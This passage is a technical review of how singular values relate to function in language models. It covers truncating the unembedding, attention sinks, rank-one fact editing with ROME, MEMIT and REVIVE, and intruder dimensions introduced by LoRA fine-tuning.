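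Changing the temperature also tests whether the bottom band matters because probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Dividing all logits by a temperature T before the softmax makes the probabilities more even when T is above 1 and more concentrated when it is below 1. If this explanation is right, the band's advantage over random changes should disappear as T grows, because every token approaches the same probability and the effect on the prediction becomes proportional to D. At T = 0.5, the band's effect was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of random changes. At T = 8, it was 0.09 to 0.30 times, almost exactly the ratio of the squared logit distances. Documents showed the same pattern without any change in temperature. In the Pythia models, the extra loss was 0.23 to 2.02 nats in the third of documents where the model was most certain and 0.01 to 0.33 nats in the third where it was least certain.

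It is less clear why training would put these distinctions at the bottom of the spectrum. Xu points to theoretical work on simplified models, in which the weights that rule out impossible continuations keep growing during training, while those that set the odds among possible ones settle at a finite size. This would explain why directions that separate plausible tokens have small singular values. It would also imply that the top directions specialize in excluding implausible tokens, but Xu's measurements did not establish that they do.

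### Truncating the unembedding

Low-rank compression of the unembedding normally removes the directions with the smallest singular values. Xu compared ways of choosing which 5, 10 or 20% of the directions to remove, without retraining afterwards. In every model and at all three levels, removing the directions with the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing a random subspace did. At 20%, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24 nats.

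Ranking the same singular directions by their expected effect on the prediction gave much better results. For each direction, Xu estimated

½E[((h − μ)·vᵢ)² σᵢ² Varₚ(uᵢ)]

from the calibration documents, where h is the normalized final hidden state and μ its average. This is the earlier formula for deleting a term, applied to the variation around the mean, with the softmax's curvature as the downstream sensitivity. At 20%, removing the directions with the lowest estimates increased the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal and by 0.28 to 1.42 nats less than removal by singular value. At most 27% of the directions chosen by the two rankings were the same.

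Ranking by singular value does harm for two reasons. The first is the softmax, whose effect the equal-length experiment isolates. The second is that the smallest singular values multiply unusually large inputs. In the eight largest models, the state's variation along the bottom band had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of its variation in a random subspace, so the experiment's random changes had to be lengthened considerably. Truncation removes all of the state's variation along the bottom band.

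Correcting for the inputs alone avoided most of the damage. Whitened truncation, which minimizes the error in the logits on calibration text without weighting tokens by probability, did better than Xu's ranking in eight of the ten models at the 5 and 10% levels and in nine at 20%. Whitened truncation has an advantage, though, because it can remove any subspace, while Xu's method can remove only singular directions. Adding the probability weighting helped in only a minority of cases, so measuring the inputs seems to matter more for compressing the unembedding than weighting tokens by probability. Even so, 47 to 63% of what whitened truncation removed at the 20% level lay in the bottom four bands, so the smallest singular values were still a useful but incomplete guide to what could be removed.

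### Evidence in favour of the ranking

Xu's results also partly support the usual view that large singular values mark important directions. In nine of the ten models, removing the top band's component increased the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats, at least as much as removing the bottom band's, which increased it by 0.17 to 1.23 nats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 0.60 nats for the top band and 0.79 for the bottom. The top band's effect per unit of squared logit distance was comparable to that of random changes (0.4 to 2.4 times as large), but removing the band moves the logits so far that the total effect is large.

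For changes of equal length, the Fisher term was lowest in the middle bands and above the random value at both ends of the spectrum. Ranking directions by singular value therefore correctly puts the top ones first, and its main error is putting the bottom ones last. Xu measured this only at the final hidden state, in models of up to 8 billion parameters and with at most 128 tokens of text. Replacing part of a state with an average can also produce states that never occur naturally, but replacing it with the component from a real document also gave a positive extra loss.

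Two earlier results seem to contradict the finding that the bottom directions matter. In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) divided the hidden state into a "semantic" part, which the unembedding turns into tokens, and a "reasoning" part, which it mostly filters out. They assigned the bottom 5% of singular directions to the reasoning part. When they removed this part in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, the tokens the model had generated still ranked at or near the top.

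They did, however, find a use for these directions. They trained a small classifier to detect false answers from the state's components along them. On a set of factual questions, the classifier scored the Qwen model's false answers higher than its correct ones 84.0% of the time, compared with 67.6% when it used randomly chosen singular directions. The bottom directions evidently contain information about whether an answer is correct, although the classifier's success doesn't show that the model itself uses that information.

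Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, removed the smallest 5, 10 and 15% of the singular values of Phi-2's unembedding matrix and tested the model on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy hardly changed. Calibration, the match between the model's confidence and how often it is right, fluctuated without consistently getting better or worse.

Xu responds that a ranking or an accuracy score can stay the same while the probabilities change. A multiple-choice score, for example, depends only on which of four answer letters ranks first. Xu also repeated the removal from *HARP* in Llama-3.1-8B, using *HARP*'s version of the singular directions. The most probable token stayed first in 47% of documents, against 68% after random removals of the same length, and the effect on the prediction was 4.3 times as large. This is strong evidence that the removal isn't harmless on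 ordinary web text, but Xu used different prompts and scoring from Hu and colleagues, whose result may still hold for the answers they tested.

In the two Qwen base models, the result depended on the measure. The bottom directions contained 47% and 69% of the state's squared length, so any removal of equal length was drastic. The top token stayed first in 15 to 16% of documents after the *HARP* removal and in only 5 to 13% after random removals, which makes the bottom directions look less important than random ones. But the *HARP* removal pushed the old top token's median rank down to 3,434 in the smaller model and 37,732 in the larger, compared with 57 and 1,110 after random removals. Its effect on the prediction was also 2.0 and 1.3 times as large as that of random removals.

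### The bottom directions before the final layer

An earlier study, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), found a different use for the same directions. Cancedda called the part of the residual stream that lies along the bottom 5% of the unembedding's singular directions "dark" because it barely shows up in the logits. He tested LLaMA-2 models with spectral filters, which keep some bands of singular directions in the residual stream and remove the rest. If the model used the dark directions only to dispose of useless output, removing them should have done little harm.

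In the 13-billion-parameter model, filtering did a great deal of harm at some layers. When Cancedda filtered the output of one early feed-forward block, the loss stayed high until the filter let the bottom 5% of singular directions through. This block writes a very long vector, almost entirely dark, into the residual stream of the first token, which makes that token an attention sink. An attention head's weights must add up to one even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve, so many heads put the spare attention on the first token. Later layers erase the vector before the model makes its prediction.

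A swap experiment supports this explanation. Cancedda swapped the filtered components between different texts at the same token position. The first token is identical in every text, so the swap left its residual stream intact and changed all the others. The sharp benefit from keeping the bottom 5% disappeared. When Cancedda instead filtered only the first token, the benefit came back.

The model could also do without many directions that rank higher. Removing the 25% of directions just above the bottom band after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, as long as the bottom band stayed. Cancedda also gave the model a prompt about viewing grizzly bears and filtered the stream after layer 3. The model produced strings of articles, single letters and numbers when the darkest directions were removed, but it wrote fluent sentences about the size of grizzly bears when a similar number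 of directions were removed and the bottom band was left intact.

The attention-sink effect is a different failure of the ranking from the one at the output. The unembedding is only one of many matrices that read the residual stream, so its singular values can't show how strongly an attention head responds to a direction. Attention sinks can't explain the output effect, because no attention heads remain after the final hidden state. Cancedda's measurements already contained a hint of the output effect. As Xu points out, removing the bottom band after the last layers raised the loss more than removing a random subspace with the same number of directions. Those removals differed in length, so the larger effect could have come from a larger change. Xu's equal-length comparison rules out that explanation.

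Cancedda studied only LLaMA-2 models and warned that others might create attention sinks differently. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) supports Cancedda's account, finding that in Llama-2-7B the first token's vector suddenly lengthens at the same layer where it starts to attract attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) supports the warning. It traced the sink in GPT-2 to several components and noted that other models have sinks despite lacking one or more of these components, so no single mechanism can be universal.

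The bottom directions may do more inside the network than support attention sinks. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) swapped the components along the bottom 5% of directions in a Llama model and in Qwen3-8B. Swaps in the final layers made both models considerably worse at predicting text, which the paper attributes to direct damage to the logits. Swaps in the first layers harmed Llama but hardly affected Qwen. On sequences whose second half repeated the first, swaps also made Qwen worse at copying, even when they covered only 64 of its 4,096 directions.

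## Rank-one model edits: what the size of an edit does and does not show

In model editing, researchers add a term to a weight matrix to change one particular fact. They therefore know the term's purpose in advance, whereas they usually have to work out the purpose of a singular direction after training. They can then compare the size of the term with its effect.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where GPT models recall facts, they added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last token of the subject, so ROME changes a matrix in one of these layers.

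### How ROME constructs an edit

ROME treats the down-projection matrix W of one feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. A key is a vector k that enters the matrix, and its value is the output Wk. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME gives this key a new value in three steps:

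1. It computes the key k\*. It runs the model on the subject preceded by 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token.
2. It searches for a value v\* by gradient descent, with the weights fixed. The search looks for an output that makes the model answer "Paris", and a penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. It adds a matrix Δ to W so that the new matrix maps k\* to v\*.

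The third step has an exact solution. Let r = v\* − Wk\* be the required change in output, and let C be the average of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. The edit must satisfy Δk\* = r. Among all the matrices that do, ROME chooses the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys least, which means minimizing Tr(ΔCΔᵀ). With a vector a of Lagrange multipliers, the minimum satisfies ΔC = ak\*ᵀ, so Δ = a(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Substituting this into Δk\* = r gives a = r/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), and therefore

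Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This is a column vector times a row vector, so it has a single input direction and a single output direction. Its only nonzero singular value is the product of the two vectors' lengths:

σ = ‖v\* − Wk\*‖ · ‖C⁻¹k\*‖ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the size of the required change. The rest depends only on the key and how it compares with ordinary keys.

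### Why equal edits can have unequal effects

Suppose keys have two coordinates whose average squared values over ordinary text are 100 and 1, so C = diag(100, 1). The table shows the edits for four keys of length 1, each with a required change of length 1. The last column is the root-mean-square change in output for ordinary keys, which equals ‖r‖/√(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

| Key | Singular value of the edit | Change for ordinary keys |
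|---|---:|---:|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| (0.995, 0.1) | 5.05 | 7.09 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four edits make exactly the requested change. The first and last have the same singular value, but the first disturbs ordinary inputs ten times as much because those inputs are ten times larger along its input direction. The second key is almost like an ordinary one, so ROME has to strongly amplify its small unusual component to distinguish it, which makes the singular value about five times larger.

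The edit's singular value also depends on scale. It doubles when the key's length is halved. In models with a gate matrix, rescaling the weights before the edit in the function-preserving way Kim described changes the edit's singular value but not the edited model's behaviour.

Even the size of the required change depends partly on the procedure, and standard edits are probably larger than necessary. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that the search for v\* overshoots. Unedited Llama-3-8B gives facts it knows an average probability of 0.49. After editing with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles many facts at once, it gave the new facts an average of 0.99. Stopping the search as soon as the new answer was the most probable one lowered this average to 0.61 and raised the success rate after 10,000 edits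 from 85.0% to 93.0%.

### Successful edits and disastrous ones

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that they built. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the success rate from 22.2% to 100.0%. On paraphrased prompts, the rate after editing was 96.4%. For related subjects whose answers should not change, the correct answer had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. In GPT-J, a larger model, the success rate was 99.9%. All of these results come from tests of one edit at a time.

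*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found single ROME edits that collapsed each of the three language models it examined, counting a model as collapsed when its perplexity exceeded 1,000. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) compared the edits that caused collapse with normal ones. The numerators in the update formula were similar, but the denominators were about a hundred times smaller for the edits that caused collapse, which made those updates exceptionally large.

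However, the new facts were not exceptionally important. A primary cause was that the implementation used inconsistent versions of the key in different parts of the formula, and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also traces the failures to this asymmetry. When the same key appears on both sides of k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, the product is a kind of squared length and is always positive, but with two different keys it can be close to zero even if neither key is short. The size of the update was still a useful warning sign, since *Rebuilding ROME* uses its norm to help identify the harmful edits.

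### One edit against the matrix's own spectrum

No published study appears to compare the size of an edit's singular value with the singular values of the matrix it changes, as a ratio. The closest is *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compares directions. They made single ROME edits, took the SVD of each edited matrix, and measured the cosine similarity between the rows of the edit and the rows of each SVD term. They then deleted the largest terms and checked which answer the model gave.

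| Model | Similarity of edit to top term | New answer remains without top term | New answer remains without top 15 terms | Original output returns without top 15 terms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-XL | 0.98 | 7.4% | 1.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 60.7% | 2.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 95.5% | 6.5% | 80.0% |

In GPT2-XL, the edit nearly coincides with the top term, which suggests that the edit's singular value is at least comparable to the original matrix's largest. In Llama 3, the edit is spread over several of the top terms. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the single updates it examined were much smaller than the original matrix, but gives no figures for this comparison. The relative size may differ between models.

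The experiment also shows that some of the original top terms mattered little. An edit adds only one term, so deleting the top 15 terms from GPT2-XL's edited matrix must also have removed the equivalent of about 14 of the original matrix's largest terms. Yet the model's average KL divergence from the original was only 0.009 after the deletion, compared with 6.0 before it. In Llama 3, deleting the top 15 terms did not lower the edited model's performance on six language-understanding tasks. These deletions affected only one matrix, so they do not show that a model could function without the top terms in every layer.

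AlphaEdit is a clearer example of a fact written outside the top terms. It restricts each update to input directions that the keys of existing facts hardly use, and it estimates those directions from 100,000 Wikipedia facts rather than from the weight matrix's singular values. Youssef and colleagues recovered the original outputs most often when they deleted the top 475 terms from each edited matrix in GPT2-XL and the top 2,162 in Llama 3. An edit can therefore change the model's answer without standing out among the largest singular values.

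With 2,162 of the 4,096 terms missing from each of five matrices, Llama 3's next token still matched the original model's in 64% of cases. The test used short factual prompts and checked only one token, so the model may have lost abilities that the test did not measure.

### What happens over thousands of edits

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. It minimizes the squared error on the new facts plus a weighted penalty for changing the outputs of ordinary keys, so unlike in ROME, a key need not map exactly to its new value. The update for a batch of 100 facts can have up to 100 singular directions in each matrix.

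Ma and colleagues compared how edits made with ROME, MEMIT and MEND accumulate in LLaMA-2 7B. MEND uses a second trained network to turn gradients into weight changes. The table gives the largest singular value of the sum of all the updates.

| Method | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
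| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |

For edits of equal size, the largest singular value would grow in proportion to their number if they all had the same directions, and would not grow at all if their input directions were all at right angles to each other and their output directions were too. Between 10 and 100 edits, MEND's value grows about ninefold, so its edits seem to share directions, while ROME's value only doubles. The largest singular value thus depends on how much the edits overlap as well as how many facts they contain. MEMIT's jump from 23 to 935 is too large to come from steady accumulation.

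As the edits accumulated, the edited matrix's largest singular value rose while its smallest hardly changed, so the ratio between them, called the condition number, also rose. Ma and colleagues prove that the condition number appears in an upper bound on how far a key would have to move to retrieve its old value after an edit. The models' general abilities fell as the condition number rose, although the bound itself does not measure how much damage occurs.

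Their remedy, PRUNE, keeps the original matrix and shrinks only the singular values of the summed update that exceed the original matrix's largest, σ₁. It replaces each such value s with σ₁ + log_α(s/σ₁), where α controls how much the values shrink. With σ₁ = 10 and α = 1.2, a singular value of 100 becomes 22.6. After 100 MEMIT edits on the ZsRE question set, LLaMA-2's performance on other tasks fell almost to zero without PRUNE but stayed close to the unedited model's with it. The model also recalled the edited facts better with PRUNE. Much of the size of the largest singular values was therefore unnecessary for storing the facts.

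Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in successive batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold under MEMIT and doubled under AlphaEdit. The matrices in neighbouring layers did not change.

This growth also changed the balance between layers. Before editing, the feed-forward part of layer 8 produced about 1% of the total length of the vectors that all layers add to the residual stream. After 10,000 edits, its share was 7% under AlphaEdit and almost 40% under MEMIT. Under MEMIT, the five edited layers together produced 85%. Because of the final normalization, longer outputs from the edited layers weaken the contributions of all the other layers. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" and suggest that it helps the edits succeed but harms the model's other abilities.

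To test this, they modified MEMIT to penalize large weight changes. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, the success rate was 85.7% with the penalty and 49.7% without it. The model also kept its performance on other tasks for longer with the penalty. Storing the facts therefore did not require the large norms, which probably contributed to the damage.

### Editing without the top directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, restrict the directions of an edit instead of its size. Their method, REVIVE, takes an update ΔW from an existing editor and writes it in terms of the singular directions of the matrix W:

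ΔW = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ

Each coefficient αᵢⱼ gives the part of the update that maps input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ. REVIVE protects the top k input directions and the top k output directions, choosing k so that the top k singular values make up 10% of the sum of all singular values. It sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever i or j is at most k, which removes every part of the update that involves a protected direction.

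Suppose W has two singular directions on each side, and REVIVE protects the first on each side. If an edit has coefficients (3, 4) in the first row and (6, 8) in the second, REVIVE removes everything except the 8. The edit's singular value falls from 11.2 to 8, and the edited matrix may no longer map the key exactly to v\*.

Far more edits succeeded with this filter, which should have made them fail if storing a fact required the top directions. The table shows GPT-J before and after 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT.

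| Measure | Before editing | MEMIT | MEMIT with REVIVE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New answer more probable than old | 15.22% | 54.03% | 97.63% |
| Same test on paraphrased prompts | 17.65% | 52.66% | 87.76% |
| Correct answer preferred for related subjects | 83.50% | 53.63% | 66.52% |
| Norm of the matrix in layer 3 | 106 | 20,947 | 163 |

A model that ranked the old and new answers at random would score about 50%, so MEMIT's 54% doesn't mean that the model learned half the facts. ZsRE shows the failure more clearly because it requires the right answer to be the most probable of all. MEMIT alone scored 0.10% on ZsRE, while MEMIT with REVIVE scored 88.88%.

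Without REVIVE, the layer 3 norm grew almost 200-fold, but the sum of the absolute values of the weights grew less than sixfold. So the growth must have been concentrated in a small share of the weights. With REVIVE, the norm grew by only 55%, although the model retained many more of the edits.

The filter also helped other editors. On ZsRE, it raised AlphaEdit's score in GPT-J from 87.84% to 97.53%. After 1,000 MEND edits, the score was 81.20% with the filter and zero without it. In Llama 3, MEMIT with REVIVE still had a success rate of 91.94% after 20,000 CounterFact edits.

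Protecting more directions can make edits less successful. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share from 10% to 30% in GPT-J, the success rate fell from 97.1% to 88.5%, and the rate on paraphrased prompts fell from 87.0% to 64.3%, though the score for related subjects rose from 67.1% to 74.9%. The upper directions may help a new fact apply across different wordings, or the stricter filter may leave too little of each edit.

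Wei Liu and colleagues criticize these tests in two papers. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises the possibility that the apparent success of editing is illusory, and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) questions the tests of whether unrelated facts stay the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but did not evaluate REVIVE with the newer measures. They also note that a high score for related subjects can mean that an editor barely changed the model. REVIVE's results show that edits outside the top directions can pass the standard tests, but a model may be able to pass them without really knowing the new facts.

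### Where a fact can go and where general ability lies

Zhang and colleagues protected the top directions because their experiments suggested that a model's general abilities depend on them. They rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 from only the largest SVD terms and tested the model on four language-understanding tasks. The largest terms, which together made up 5% of the sum of singular values, recovered about 62.6% of the original performance. This supports the usual ranking of directions by singular value, although performance may be easier to preserve on tasks with only a few possible answers than on open-ended writing.

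A second experiment makes a stronger case. Deleting a top term changes the weights more than deleting a bottom one, so Zhang and colleagues instead added random changes of equal norm to different parts of the spectrum. They divided the directions into ten groups, each with a tenth of the sum of singular values. In one version, each change read from one group's input directions and wrote to random combinations of output directions. Changes to the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the bottom three had little or no effect. Results were similar when the changes read from random combinations of input directions and wrote to one group's output directions.

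The first version mainly measures how much the inputs vary along each group of directions, and the second mainly measures how sensitive later layers are to that group, according to the earlier formula for the effect of a change. Neither depends directly on the singular values, so the directions with large singular values in these matrices also seem to have large inputs and high downstream sensitivity. Ranking by size works well under those conditions. In the unembedding, however, Xu found that changes along the bottom directions did more harm than random changes of equal length.

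It is less certain that damage to the top directions causes the collapse after many edits. Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds. By the end, the matrix's top singular vectors were almost at right angles to the original ones, and the model had collapsed. But a large enough new term can rank first without changing the old top term, which then ranks second. The timing also matches imperfectly, since performance deteriorated rapidly after round 10 but the overall similarity of the top directions dropped sharply only after about round 15.

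REVIVE's success also doesn't show whether the size or the direction of an edit causes the damage, because the filter keeps the norm small too. The penalty that Gupta and colleagues added to MEMIT prevented much of the damage without protecting any particular singular directions. Comparing REVIVE with a filter that removes equally large parts of each update along random directions would help separate the effects of size and direction.

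An editing method can evidently write a new fact along directions with smaller singular values, even if general ability depends more on the larger ones. The new term needs only an input direction that picks out the subject and an output direction that later layers respond to. This doesn't show that pretraining stores facts along such directions. When Youssef and colleagues deleted the top terms of one matrix, many original answers survived, but the model may have recalled them from the remaining terms, other layers, or both.

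## Low-rank fine-tuning and intruder dimensions

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original matrices fixed and learns a small addition to each one. Like a rank-one edit, the addition has few singular directions, but they are learned in training instead of calculated from a formula. LoRA often introduces new directions that rank among those with the largest singular values in a matrix. Researchers can shrink these singular values and see which abilities change.

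### How LoRA changes a matrix

For an original matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is an m-by-r matrix and A is an r-by-n matrix, so the added matrix has rank at most r. The constant α scales it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA rests on the hypothesis that the weight changes needed in fine-tuning have low rank. LoRA is common both in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and in reinforcement learning, where it receives rewards for its own answers (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*).

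LoRA training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model is unchanged at first. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and η the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, the first step of full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG, while LoRA's first step changes it by −η(α/r)²GA₀ᵀA₀, where A₀ is the starting value of A. Multiplying by A₀ᵀA₀ discards every part of the gradient outside r random input directions. Later steps also adjust A, but LoRA's total change never has more than r directions, whereas full fine-tuning can spread its changes over hundreds.

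### Detecting an intruder

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, compared the singular vectors of matrices before and after fine-tuning. They defined an intruder dimension as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that resembles no singular vector of the original. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the SVD of the original matrix and of the fine-tuned one.
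2. Take the k output directions with the largest singular values in the fine-tuned matrix. In the main tests, k is 10.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each with every output direction of the original matrix.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a threshold ε.

The comparison has to ignore the sign of the cosine, because flipping the signs of both singular vectors in a term leaves the term unchanged. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine in the definition.

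An intruder dimension can be a combination of the original singular directions. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular directions on each side, with singular values between 1 and 2, and we add a term of size 10 whose input and output directions each have a component of 0.1 along every original one. This term dominates the new matrix, whose top output direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with each original output direction, even though it is a combination of them. A new singular vector may therefore recombine features that the model already had. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that LoRA favours features that were already common in the pre-training data.

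Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older language model that predicts masked words, on six classification tasks. They also examined LLaMA-7B models trained to follow instructions and LLaMA2-7B models trained on code or mathematics. The LLaMA2 models came from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning.

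LoRA produced intruders among the top ten directions of RoBERTa's matrices at ranks up to 16, and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, which count fairly similar vectors as intruders. A rank-2,048 LoRA model also had none. The two methods differ less further down the spectrum. In the models trained on code, they had similar distributions of intruders when intruders were counted across whole matrices.

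Learning rate also affects the number of intruder dimensions. In a test at a fixed rank, higher learning rates produced more of them. In the main RoBERTa runs, the learning rate was inversely proportional to the rank, so the rank-1 models trained at 64 times the learning rate of the rank-64 models. The product BA also seems to contribute, since multiplying two matrices can exaggerate the differences between their singular values. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with all its singular values at 1 and trained only B, the number of high-ranking intruders fell sharply.

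### Intruders and forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model already had, which researchers call forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with rank-8 LoRA on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured forgetting as the loss on a sample of RoBERTa's pre-training text, and took measurements throughout training at several learning rates. The number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting and −0.34 with accuracy on the new task. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlations were 0.59 and −0.32. In both models, only the correlation with forgetting was statistically significant.

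The lack of a link between intruder dimensions and accuracy is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the reported p-values imply only about 15 measurements for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2. The link with forgetting is much clearer, but a higher learning rate or longer training could increase both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. Intruders also can't explain all forgetting, because fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders but usually forgot more than LoRA models. LoRA models forgot more only in some settings, such as high learning rates that produced many intruders.

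### Shrinking an intruder

To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the size of the highest-ranking intruder in each matrix that had one. The new matrix was

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

where ΔW is LoRA's addition and σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is the intruder's term in the SVD of the fine-tuned matrix. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the term. The table shows percentage changes relative to the unmodified fine-tuned model. MetaMath is a collection of mathematics problems, Magicoder a collection of programming tasks, and QQP a test of whether two questions mean the same thing.

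| Model, task and LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA2-7B, MetaMath, 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MetaMath, 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% | +0.5% | −15.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, Magicoder, 16 | −1.6% | −37.5% | −0.1% | −13.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, Magicoder, 256 | −4.3% | −12.8% | −0.9% | −7.0% |
| RoBERTa, QQP, 8 | −1.6% | −50.6% | 0.0% | −33.2% |
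| RoBERTa, MNLI, 1 | −8.3% | −14.5% | −0.6% | −11.0% |

In the rank-256 MetaMath model, shrinking each top intruder dimension by 70% barely reduced accuracy and cut forgetting by a third. The same change reduced the rank-16 model's accuracy much more. Milder shrinking worked more consistently. At λ = 0.7, none of the twelve models tested lost more than 2.7% of its accuracy, and forgetting fell by 4% to 33%.

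Nearly complete removal was often harmful. At λ = 0.1, the rank-1 MNLI model lost 18.7% of its accuracy, and its forgetting fell by 13.3%, slightly less than it fell at λ = 0.3. Full removal did not return the rank-1 RoBERTa models to their original performance. Some matrices had no intruder, so LoRA's additions to them remained. In the others, the intruder had slightly rotated the remaining singular directions, because singular directions must be at right angles to each other.

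In the RoBERTa models, Shuttleworth and colleagues also shrank an original direction from the same matrix with a singular value close to the intruder's. Forgetting increased sharply, and accuracy on the new task fell more than when they shrank the intruder. Shrinking the intruder had reduced forgetting, so that benefit doesn't come from a general tolerance for smaller top directions.

An intruder dimension is larger than the new task requires, and its size harms the model's older abilities. A large singular value can therefore have a strong causal effect and still be a poor guide to what the model learned. In the rank-256 MetaMath model, most of the top direction's size is surplus, so it is a poor measure of the model's new mathematical skill. This can happen when the first few tenths of a direction's size provide most of its benefit, as with direction A in the earlier example. Accuracy may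 not capture the full effect of this size, though, because it measures only whether an answer is right, not how confident the model is.

Moderate shrinking may help so much because, in the earlier formula for deleting a term, damage grows with the square of the term's size. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, obtain the same pattern for forgetting in a linear model that was already optimal for the old data. Multiplying an added term's size by 0.7 roughly halves the damage, and multiplying it by 0.1 removes 99%. Scaling by 0.7 should therefore achieve about 52% of the improvement from scaling by 0.1. In the QQP model, it achieved 64%.

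The damage also depends on how much the old inputs vary along the term's input direction, which the search for intruders does not measure. An intruder that responded only to inputs absent from the old data would do no harm. The search can therefore identify suspicious directions, but one has to run the model to find out whether they are harmful.

Intruders can also build up over several rounds of training. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging LoRA's addition into the weights after each one, every task added its own intruders. The LoRA models lost earlier abilities faster than a fully fine-tuned model, and the lowest-rank models, which had the most intruders, lost them fastest. This part of the study did not shrink the intruders, so it doesn't show how much of the decline they caused.

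### Large terms within LoRA's addition

The evidence for ranking terms by singular value is stronger when the SVD is of LoRA's addition alone. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to favour the preferred answer in a pair. They trained two LoRA additions from the same original model, one mainly on tasks with short, direct solutions and the other on a mix with more multi-step reasoning tasks. They separated the 16 largest terms of each addition from the rest.

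The largest terms alone produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while the smaller terms alone left the model close to its original state. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues combined the large terms from one run with the small terms from another, the model behaved more like the run that supplied the large terms. But the large terms also make up more of the addition's total size, so these results do not show that they have more effect per unit of size. Training only the leading directions also failed to reproduce the full result, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

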